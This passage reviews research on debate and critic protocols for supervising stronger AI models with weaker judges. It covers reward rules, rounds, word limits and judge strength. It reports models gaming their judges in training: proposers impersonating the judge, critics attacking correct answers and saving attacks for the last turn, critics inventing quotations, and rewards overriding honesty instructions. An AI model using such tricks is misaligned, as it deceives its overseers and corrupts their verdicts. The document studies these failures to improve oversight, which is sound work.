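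These figures assume that the critic is sincere and makes different mistakes from the proposer. Two copies of a model will often share a false belief, and then the critic will sincerely endorse the mistake. Open debate has an advantage because the second debater has to oppose the first, even if it would have given the same answer. In the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues, whenever the model chose a wrong answer, a copy of it argued for an answer it had rejected. In those cases, judges did much better with debate than with consultancy. If both copies had been free to choose, they might have agreed on the wrong answer most of the time.

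Forced opposition has a weakness too. If models are less persuasive when they argue against their beliefs, as Carro and colleagues found, the opponent is at a disadvantage in every such debate. This helps the judge when the model chose the right answer but hurts the judge when it chose the wrong one.

Training could also remove the adversary by teaching the two models to cooperate. If both earn a reward whenever the judge accepts an answer they agree on, the critic can earn rewards by endorsing every answer. Elasky and colleagues did not train their models, so they did not test whether this would happen.

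A critic that is free to agree may still be rewarded for objecting. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Under both prompts, the critic's reward was the share of votes that the proposer lost. If confirming a correct solution raised the proposer's votes from six out of eight to eight, the critic's reward would fall from 0.25 to zero. Training on that reward would discourage the critic from confirming correct solutions, even under the prompt that tells it to.

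## What debaters and critics are rewarded for in training

Before training, a critic mostly follows its prompt. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not it matches the prompt. A protocol that works well with untrained models can therefore fail once the models are trained under it.

Training can reverse which kind of mistake critics typically make. When Elasky and colleagues let untrained critics agree or disagree, the critics' errors were more often endorsements of wrong answers than invented objections to correct ones, in every pairing of models. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 also conceded often at first, but rarely did late in training. A designer who had tested only untrained critics would have prepared for them to miss errors and been unprepared for the errors they invented after training.

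Training also favours tricks that work on many questions. Kenton and colleagues saw a sign of this when they cut their training set to a fifth of its size. Reward on new questions fell much more for a model trained on an answer key than for one trained on a judge's verdicts. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit it uses everywhere.

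### How the payoff shapes a critic

Suppose a critic can either endorse an answer or object to it, and the judge accepts the answer with these invented probabilities:

| | Critic endorses | Critic objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 95% | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 70% | 20% |

An honest critic endorses correct answers and objects to wrong ones. The reward rule determines whether the critic scores higher by being honest. The next table gives the critic's average reward under three rules. Under the third rule, a checker examines each objection and takes away one point if it flags the objection as invented. It flags 70% of invented objections and 10% of real ones.

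| Reward rule | Correct answer: endorse | Correct answer: object | Wrong answer: endorse | Wrong answer: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for a rejection | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 point for a true verdict | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 point for a rejection, with a penalty for spurious objections | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

**Reward for rejection.** A critic rewarded when an answer is rejected does best by always objecting, and it has no honest way to win when the answer is correct. The game is also zero-sum if the proposer receives the rest of the point, but this doesn't cause the dishonesty. In a zero-sum debate where both sides choose their answers, each debater can defend the truth and still hope to win.

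As the proposer improves, the critic spends more of its practice attacking correct answers. If the proposer is right 60% of the time, 40% of the critic's practice involves real errors. That share falls to 5% if the proposer is right 95% of the time.

A critic rewarded for the true verdict does best by being honest, whether the proposer's answer is right or wrong. But the developer must know the true verdict to give this reward, and could use that knowledge to reward the proposer directly. The rule is therefore mainly useful for training a critic on questions with known answers, in the hope that it stays honest on others.

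**Penalizing spurious criticism** requires someone to check the objection, which may be easier than solving the problem. In the example, any penalty between 0.5 and 5 points makes honesty the critic's best strategy. If the penalty is smaller, the critic still gains by inventing objections, and a larger one discourages it from reporting real errors. With a poor checker that flags 30% of invented objections and 20% of real ones as spurious, the range shrinks to about 1.2 to 2.5 points.

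A judge that can declare a draw doesn't have to rule on arguments it can't follow. But if a draw counts as half a win, a debater with a 20% chance of winning gains by making the debate too confusing to decide. Giving both sides nothing for a draw removes this gain, but a debater that expects to lose still gives up little by causing confusion.

The example also shows how a proposer can improve while the verdicts get worse. The proposer's incentive to be right is the difference between how often the judge accepts its correct answers and how often it accepts its wrong ones. This difference is 40 points (60% minus 20%) with a critic that always objects, and 25 points with one that always endorses. But if the proposer is right three quarters of the time, the judge is accurate 65% of the time with the critic that always objects and 79% of the time with the one that always endorses. Arcadia Alignment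 notes that the judge can help a proposer improve without itself becoming more accurate, as long as its signal is informative on average.

### Rewarding debaters for winning

In early training experiments, two debaters argued for different assigned answers. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan trained versions of Claude 2 on questions about stories hidden from the judge. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's. Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its own answer minus the score for the other answer, which made the debate zero-sum.

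The debaters became more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. When Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge given the same training without seeing any debates stayed at about 67%, so the judge that saw debates had learned something about assessing arguments. The research plan for these runs also allowed draws when neither side made a complete and convincing case.

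Arnesen and colleagues raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points by training only the debaters. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to persuade a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts and then left unchanged. The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%, and their reward never depended on the true answer. The researchers also trained consultants, whose win rate rose from 36% to 50% with no gain in judge accuracy.

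Arnesen and colleagues tried rewarding debaters with the judge's confidence in their side, the logarithm of that confidence, or the log odds. Debaters trained on plain confidence beat those trained on the other two in nearly 60% of debates.

The same study added two baselines between debate and consultancy to find out why debate did better. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

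| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between debate and single consultancy come from judges hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Replies can account for at most the other two, and probably less, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, where debaters couldn't reply.

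An opponent may have mattered more during training than during the debate. By the end of training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before. The consultants quoted 70% fewer than before, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated their first. The debaters' skills also transferred better to a new judge. Their win rates with the original judge and an untrained GPT-4o judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently, the consultants had learned what persuaded one particular judge, while the debaters had learned to present evidence that either judge could use.

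Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared two rewards under otherwise identical rules. One rewarded a debater for winning, and the other rewarded both debaters when the judge chose the right answer. They changed the prompts rather than the models' weights, starting with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rational argument and emotional appeal. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly discarded the weaker half of the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest.

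Prompts selected for winning lost less accuracy on new questions than prompts selected for correct verdicts in 83% of the combinations of model size and number of training questions. They also often matched or beat those prompts' accuracy on the new questions. The advantage was most consistent with very few training questions, where a prompt selected for correct verdicts can easily overfit. With 100 training questions and a mid-sized model, selecting for correct verdicts worked slightly better.

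However, in one run the deceptive prompts overtook the rational ones in the last two generations, so a longer run might have been less favourable to truth. Reedi and colleagues advise against rewarding persuasion alone and suggest combining it with a reward for truth.

### Critics that find more flaws and invent some

Rewarding the critique itself instead of the verdict avoids some of these problems. The first large experiments with critics did not reward them for winning. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human criticisms of summaries. People who saw eight of the models' critiques found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone.

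Help hardly changed the share of criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid, which was 71% with help and 73% without. But people wrote more criticisms with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

The critic in this experiment had to find fault even with a perfect summary. A separate score estimated whether a summary had any flaws, so a developer could use it to decide when to ask for criticism. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect flaws they did not state. Rewarding criticism might therefore lead a model to report real flaws it would otherwise leave out, as well as encourage it to invent some.

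McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a reward based on human rankings to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions supplied CriticGPT's reward. Because the contractors knew about at least one real bug, they could tell a critique that found it from one that only sounded thorough. They also had instructions to mark down trivial and invented problems.

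Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT still invented more problems than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT without this training. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by adding a bonus for each passage a critique singled out, but they did not know which balance would be best for training. People working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone.

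Planting errors is a practical way to reward a critic for being right without an answer key for every task. Its main weakness is that planted errors differ from the ones models make on their own.

Even a reward for the right assessment can leave room for invention. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a mathematical proof and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If experts gave the score s and the verifier gave s′, its reward was

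1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose a proof has one gap and deserves a score of 0.5. A verifier that misses the gap, reports an error in a correct step, and gives the proof 0.5 still gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the second model's rating, so an invented problem could reduce the reward to zero even if the score was right.

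The average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second model supplied both those quality ratings and part of the reward, so some of the gain may reflect the verifier learning to write criticism that this model rates highly. The verifier was still useful for training, since a model trained with it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders.

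Shao and colleagues needed expert scores at first, but automatic checks fully replaced the experts in the last two rounds. This worked because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the premise of debate.

When true answers are available, training can reward a critic more precisely for its effect on a solution. *ReCrit* (2026) compares the solution before and after criticism. It gives the largest rewards for correcting a wrong solution and a smaller reward for leaving a right one right. It penalises turning a right solution into a wrong one. The penalty for leaving a wrong solution wrong is light, because the critic may be unable to solve the problem, and a heavier penalty could teach the model to change answers blindly.

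### A critic that attacked correct answers

Under the simplest rule, the critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the answer. In 2026, researchers used this rule to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, which played both proposer and critic on difficult school competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with no critic and another directly on the true answers.

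The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. As the team expected, debate with the weak judge did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

In the longer version of the protocol, where the critic answered the proposer's rebuttal, the weak judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps as it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, with little regard for whether the criticism was true. It also learned to appear agreeable in its first speech and save the attack for its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more correct answers as training went on, but the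 increase was slower.

The team attributes the problem to rules that gave the critic the last word and no reward for honesty. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write closing statements at the same time. They don't know whether such changes would solve the problem or just lead the critic to use subtler tricks.

The proposer probably kept improving because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at each problem and rewarded each attempt relative to the average. If the judge became equally strict with all eight, the effect cancelled out. If it rejected every answer, though, all eight attempts would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing.

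The evidence that debate improved the proposer is preliminary. The comparison uses one training run per method, and the team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the version without a critic. They also did not test an untrained critic, so the runs don't show whether training the critic helped.

### Training that kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues trained a more capable model on harder problems and got a better result for the judge. They started from a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. They did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the model in training soon surpassed it.

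The study compared three ways of training. In the first, the judge voted on a proposer's solution without hearing from a critic. In the second, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted. In the third, an answer key replaced the judge, which gives an approximate upper limit for the other two. In the first two, the answer key was used only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened to the judge |
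|---|---|---|
| Proposer and judge only | 72.6% | Its verdicts became steadily less reliable |
| Proposer, critic and judge | 74.7% | Its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer |
| Answer key | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of accuracy during training more important. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. A developer with no answer key would see only the reward and might keep training until most of the gain was gone. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped.

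The models' behaviour fits these numbers. Without a critic, the proposer learned to add text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Such text appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way through. The proposer also relied on an authoritative tone and unjustified shortcuts. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not develop the same tricks, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

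The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had really skipped, but it also learned to make less honest objections, quibbling about ambiguous wording in the problem. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

The results combine three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak. Its learning rate was four times lower, to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer.

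### Rewards that override prompts

Kenton and colleagues told one critic to confirm correct solutions and another to attack every solution. By the end of training, the first behaved just like the second, because the reward for rejections had overridden the first critic's instruction to be honest.

Rewarding the proposer for winning votes can also correct a bad instruction. In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first, its accuracy was much lower than a normally prompted model's, and it made unexplained leaps in its reasoning and sometimes mentioned its instruction in the solution. Training then raised its accuracy to a peak similar to the normally prompted model's, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer.

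With a weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to mislead. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it. The reward corrected the effect of the proposer's instruction because lying lost the proposer votes, but not the effect of the critic's, because lying helped the critic win.

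This evidence about bad instructions is encouraging, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might behave differently from one prompted to lie. It might also detect when it had to be honest to avoid being corrected.

### Paying for the truth and other attempts

Kenton and colleagues tried rewarding the critic for the true verdict, the obvious remedy if rewards override prompts. They used a frozen proposer's solutions and the answer key. In one version, the critic acted as the judge and earned a reward for classifying the solution correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. In the other, it earned a reward for persuading a frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

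The critic could therefore tell many right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble conveying this to the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Either would weaken the training signal. If a good critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 73%, it earns the critic only three points more than a useless one, a difference that random variation in eight votes easily hides. Rewarding the critic for the truth may remove its incentive to lie without teaching it to explain the truth persuasively.

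Two other methods without a critic did worse than the ordinary version:

- **Comparing two solutions.** The judge read two attempts and chose the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. Judge hacking set in faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.
- **Numbered steps.** The proposer had to divide its solution into short steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

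In preliminary debates, allowing draws or freezing the critic worked no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, by contrast, adding a critic helped, but selecting the critic's most damaging critique added almost nothing. This is compatible with the earlier result if a fixed critic is good enough at first and fails later. A long training run gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses, and best-of-N does not. Arcadia also thinks its selection may have been too weak to show the benefit of a stronger critic.

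### Why the two 2026 training studies differ

The proposer became more accurate in both the Qwen and Gemini experiments, but the two differed in whether the judge stayed reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of the problems. In their view, the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and its judge could already assess the answers, so the Qwen team handicapped the model by limiting how long it could reason. Their own Gemini model still had much to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions.

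This explanation fits the incentives, because a critic that mostly sees correct answers has few real errors to practise on and earns most of its reward by inventing objections. In the Gemini experiment, by contrast, about a quarter of the proposer's answers were still wrong at peak accuracy, so the critic could often win by finding a real mistake.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because in preliminary runs of the Gemini experiment the critic also came to win almost every debate until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of its critiques. They now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless the designer restricts the players. The Qwen team's finding may therefore be what usually happens when the critic isn't effectively restricted.

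The judges also differed in strength. Llama 3.1 8B was far weaker than the Qwen debaters, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite started slightly stronger than the model it judged. A better judge slowed the decline in the Qwen experiment but did not stop it. Having the last word explains less of the difference, since the critic spoke last in the main runs of both studies. However, only the Qwen critic had an earlier speech in which it could feign agreement.

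Nobody has yet changed these conditions one at a time. Repeating the Qwen experiment once with harder problems and once with a tighter limit on the critic would show how much each condition contributed.

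## How many turns and how many words

A debate gets longer if the debaters take more turns or write more in each turn. The judge reads the same amount whether each debater writes one 300-word speech or three 100-word speeches, but the debaters can answer each other only in the three-speech version.

The argument for more turns is that debaters are more likely to answer a false claim. In a three-round debate, a debater can state its case, criticise its opponent's, and then defend its own. Successive exchanges can also narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it, and several of the protocols with proofs rely on this. The argument for fewer turns is that each one costs money, takes attention, and gives the wrong side another chance to persuade the judge.

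### Two early experiments that found no benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debates in which each side had one turn. Paid writers read stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, adding one to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments. The crowdworkers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments.

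The writers in the first experiment had argued without seeing the other side's case, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies to work. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a second experiment. Newly hired writers attacked each of the original arguments, again with quotations. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each verdict and could consult the story. They gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the counter-arguments, and could abstain if they were less than about 60% sure.

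| What the judge had besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| All quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| All quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the incentives so that abstaining was the better choice for judges who were less than 75% sure, abstentions roughly tripled. The share of wrong answers was then 13% to 14%, whether or not judges saw arguments.

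Bad writing doesn't seem to be the reason. In a sample the researchers graded, the arguments averaged more than 7 out of 10, and those for correct answers scored higher than those for wrong ones. But the design left debate little to add, because the judges could read the story and the comparison group already had the debaters' quotations. The exchange also ended with the counter-arguments, so nobody defended an argument against criticism.

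### Letting the judge decide when to stop

In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results with a story hidden from the judge, skilled debaters and no fixed number of rounds. Length alone can't explain the improvement, but their rule for ending a debate is useful in its own right.

The judge received a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability it finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times it chose to continue. Raising p from 80% to 83% is just enough to pay for one more round. The debaters paid no such penalty. If they had, a debater that expected to lose could have gained by losing faster, for instance by making a worse argument.

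Judges used 2.7 rounds on average in human debates and 4.0 in human consultancies. A judge who said "50%" and stopped at once would have scored −1. After the penalty for time used, judges did better than that only in human debates, where they averaged −0.89. They averaged −1.24 in human consultancies and below −1 in both formats when GPT-4 argued.

Judges sometimes stopped too soon. In 25% of the debates they got wrong, they decided after a single round, and in another 8% they ended the debate immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. But these percentages come from only about 24 mistaken verdicts, and the rule's value also depends on how often judges who stopped early were right.

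Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length in advance, comparing debates of one to six rounds on 400 questions about stories the judges could not see. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate as debates grew longer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds in their main experiments because they considered this the minimum for a reasonable exchange and wanted to avoid the early stopping seen in 2023. Arnesen and colleagues also found no gain from a second turn, even though they trained a separate model for one-turn debates.

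People can benefit from a fairly short debate even without a hidden text. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit chosen to keep the judges' attention. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They had more mistakes to correct than the judges in the study by Parrish and colleagues, who were right about three quarters of the time without any arguments. Carro and colleagues did not compare debate lengths, so their results don't establish whether three turns were better than one.

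### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a proposer-critic exchange needs rebuttals. In the full version, the critic responds to the proposer's answer, and both models then write two more speeches without seeing the other's current one. In the openings-only version, the judge sees only the answer and the critic's first response.

For the three pairings of models where debate beat consultancy, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

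| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Answer and first critique | Full consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
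| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Rebuttals changed the debate score by less than 0.02 in seven of the eight rows. In the other, with the weakest models on mathematics, they lowered it by 0.05.

Extra speeches did more harm in consultancy. On all three mathematics rows, the judge did worse, by 0.07 to 0.11, when the proposer continued to defend its answer than when it simply gave the answer. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues read, judges wrongly agreed much more often after a full consultancy. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that consultancies improved as they grew longer because dishonest consultants became less persuasive. The results probably differ because the judges in that earlier experiment couldn't see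 the story and could ask questions, so each round might bring new evidence, whereas here the judge already had the whole problem and answer, so extra speeches added only more advocacy.

The critic in the openings-only version has read the answer it is discussing, so its opening is already a kind of reply. Elasky and colleagues removed only the response to the critique and everything after it. Their result therefore supports having one critique, but not continuing beyond it. The judges in the successful pairings were also about as accurate as the critic, which suggests that they largely adopted its verdict and would have gained little from further turns.

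None of these models had been trained to win debates, so Elasky and colleagues draw a conclusion only about reaching verdicts and leave open whether rebuttals help in training.

### Extra rounds against an optimised proposer

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to test whether more rounds help when the proposer's answers are selected to persuade the judge. The 28 questions in the main experiment were programming problems, proofs in the computer-checkable language Lean, and ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then judged the exchanges.

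Adding a critique reduced judge hacking on both programming and Lean. The proposer won less often and was more accurate. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and also helped on the ARC puzzles, but on Lean it led the proposer to win more often with less accurate proofs.

More rounds also mean more computation, so the proposer might have done as well by thinking for longer. To check, Arcadia let a proposer without an opponent think for as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. This improved accuracy on all three kinds of task. It worked better than debate on Lean, but worse on programming and ARC.

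Part of debate's advantage may come from averaging, because the researchers scored each solution by the judge's responses to many critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia's results found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critiques mattered little except in programming debates with rebuttals. A training run that samples only one critique per solution might therefore gain less from the extra round.

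The small number of questions is a more basic limitation. Only ten were programming problems, and the researchers had picked questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time. They found broadly similar trends on 30 randomly selected questions. Larger tests are expensive because every extra round multiplies the number of exchanges. The full set of exchanges took about 52,500 model calls per question, which cost roughly $500.

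One of the programming problems suggests how a rebuttal could mislead a judge. The proposer's program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle one, the formula gives 6. One critic worked through this case, also got 6, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another critic got 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct number is 5. In a rebuttal, the proposer could have truthfully pointed out the critic's mistake, and a weak judge might then have accepted the faulty program. It isn't clear whether such rebuttals explain the result on Lean.

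### A rebuttal for a weakened judge

Kenton and colleagues tested an extra round in full training in 2026. In some runs, they turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself.

With the weaker judge, training worked best with an answer, a critique and a rebuttal, next best with an answer and a critique, and worst with an answer alone. The order was the same for the proposer's accuracy and the reliability of the judge's verdicts. Adding the rebuttal brought the proposer's accuracy close to the level it reached when the standard judge saw only an answer and a critique. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a rebuttal showed no advantage because the critique already kept the verdicts reliable.

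The transcripts suggest that the weakened judge needed the extra turn so that the proposer could answer the critic. When the critic spoke last, it often invented quotations or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge believed it. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer could reply. But the proposer also learned to use capital letters and accuse the critic in its rebuttals.

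The rebuttal also gave the proposer the final turn, so the benefit may not come from the number of turns alone. In the training runs with Qwen3-30B, the critic had the final turn in the longer version and learned to exploit it.

### When another round pays

A simple model helps explain why the same round can be useful in one experiment and useless or harmful in another. Let A be the judge's accuracy without the extra round. Suppose the round corrects a share x of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share y of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

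(1 − A)x − Ay

If a round of debate corrects 30% of a judge's wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of its correct ones, a judge that starts at 60% accuracy gains 6 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 6. The two effects cancel out at 75%. A weaker judge has more wrong verdicts to correct, so it can benefit from a round that would make a stronger judge worse. But a weaker judge may also be easier to confuse, in which case the round would overturn more of its correct verdicts. This would explain why longer debates hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4 Turbo.

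Optimising the debaters changes all three numbers. As a proposer learns to fool the judge, A falls, leaving more mistakes for a further round to correct. This fits Arcadia's programming results. But the debaters can also learn to exploit the new round, as the Qwen critic did, which raises y. With the untrained debaters of Elasky and colleagues, x and y were close to zero because the verdict almost never changed.

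A designer can measure x and y by taking exchanges between debaters trained with the extra round, judging each exchange with and without that round, and counting the verdicts that change in each direction.

### Verbosity and word limits

Judges tend to favour longer speeches. When Khan and colleagues had debaters revise their arguments in response to criticism, the revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the debaters' ratings rose with length.

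This tournament doesn't completely separate bias from substance, since a longer argument can contain more evidence. Khan and colleagues still controlled length, asking for 100 words and rejecting any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150.

In training, verbosity can decide who wins. When Kenton and colleagues did preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

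The researchers therefore limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. They did not limit the proposer's original solution or either side's private reasoning, so the critic could still search for mistakes at length before writing. Training and peak accuracy were similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

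The economic work on disclosure costs suggests that penalizing every word could lead a debater to omit useful evidence, whereas a limit of this kind imposes no penalty on evidence that fits. The limit can still exclude something important. Showing that a program fails on one input may take a sentence, but explaining a subtle gap in a proof may take several paragraphs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits stop the critic from explaining some errors in enough detail, even where more detail might help the judge. They suggest that better protocols or stronger judges might allow longer critiques without encouraging judge hacking.

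## How far the debaters outmatch the judge

How much argument a judge can handle depends partly on how far the debaters outmatch it. This can mean three different things, and each affects the verdict in its own way:

- **The solving gap** is how much more often a debater solves a problem alone than the judge does.
- **The checking gap** is how much better the critic is than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
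- **The persuasion gap** lies between the two debaters. It is how much more often one of them wins when both defend the true answer equally often.

Suppose the judge can multiply but can't find factors. If a proposer writes that 391 is 17 times 23, the judge can check this as well as any critic. The solving gap is large, but there is no checking gap, so a critic would add nothing. If the proposer instead writes that 391 is prime, a critic who knows the factors can see the mistake but the judge can't. Now there is a checking gap, and the critic can close it in one line by stating the factors.

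### Weak judges in the 2024 experiments

Early debate experiments mostly relied on an information gap, such as a story that only the debaters could read. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues added six tasks on which the debaters were instead more capable than the judge. These covered university subjects, common misconceptions, formal logic, graduate-level science, school mathematics, and questions about images. Each of these tasks, and each of the three with a text hidden from the judge, had 128 questions. The judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also used for every debater.

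With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy throughout. Against a judge answering alone, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
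| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

(The last column leaves out the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge. Debate made no significant difference there.)

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to benefit much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to gain from copies of itself when it could see everything they could. The two judges of intermediate strength are therefore the best stand-ins for a supervisor overseeing stronger models, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

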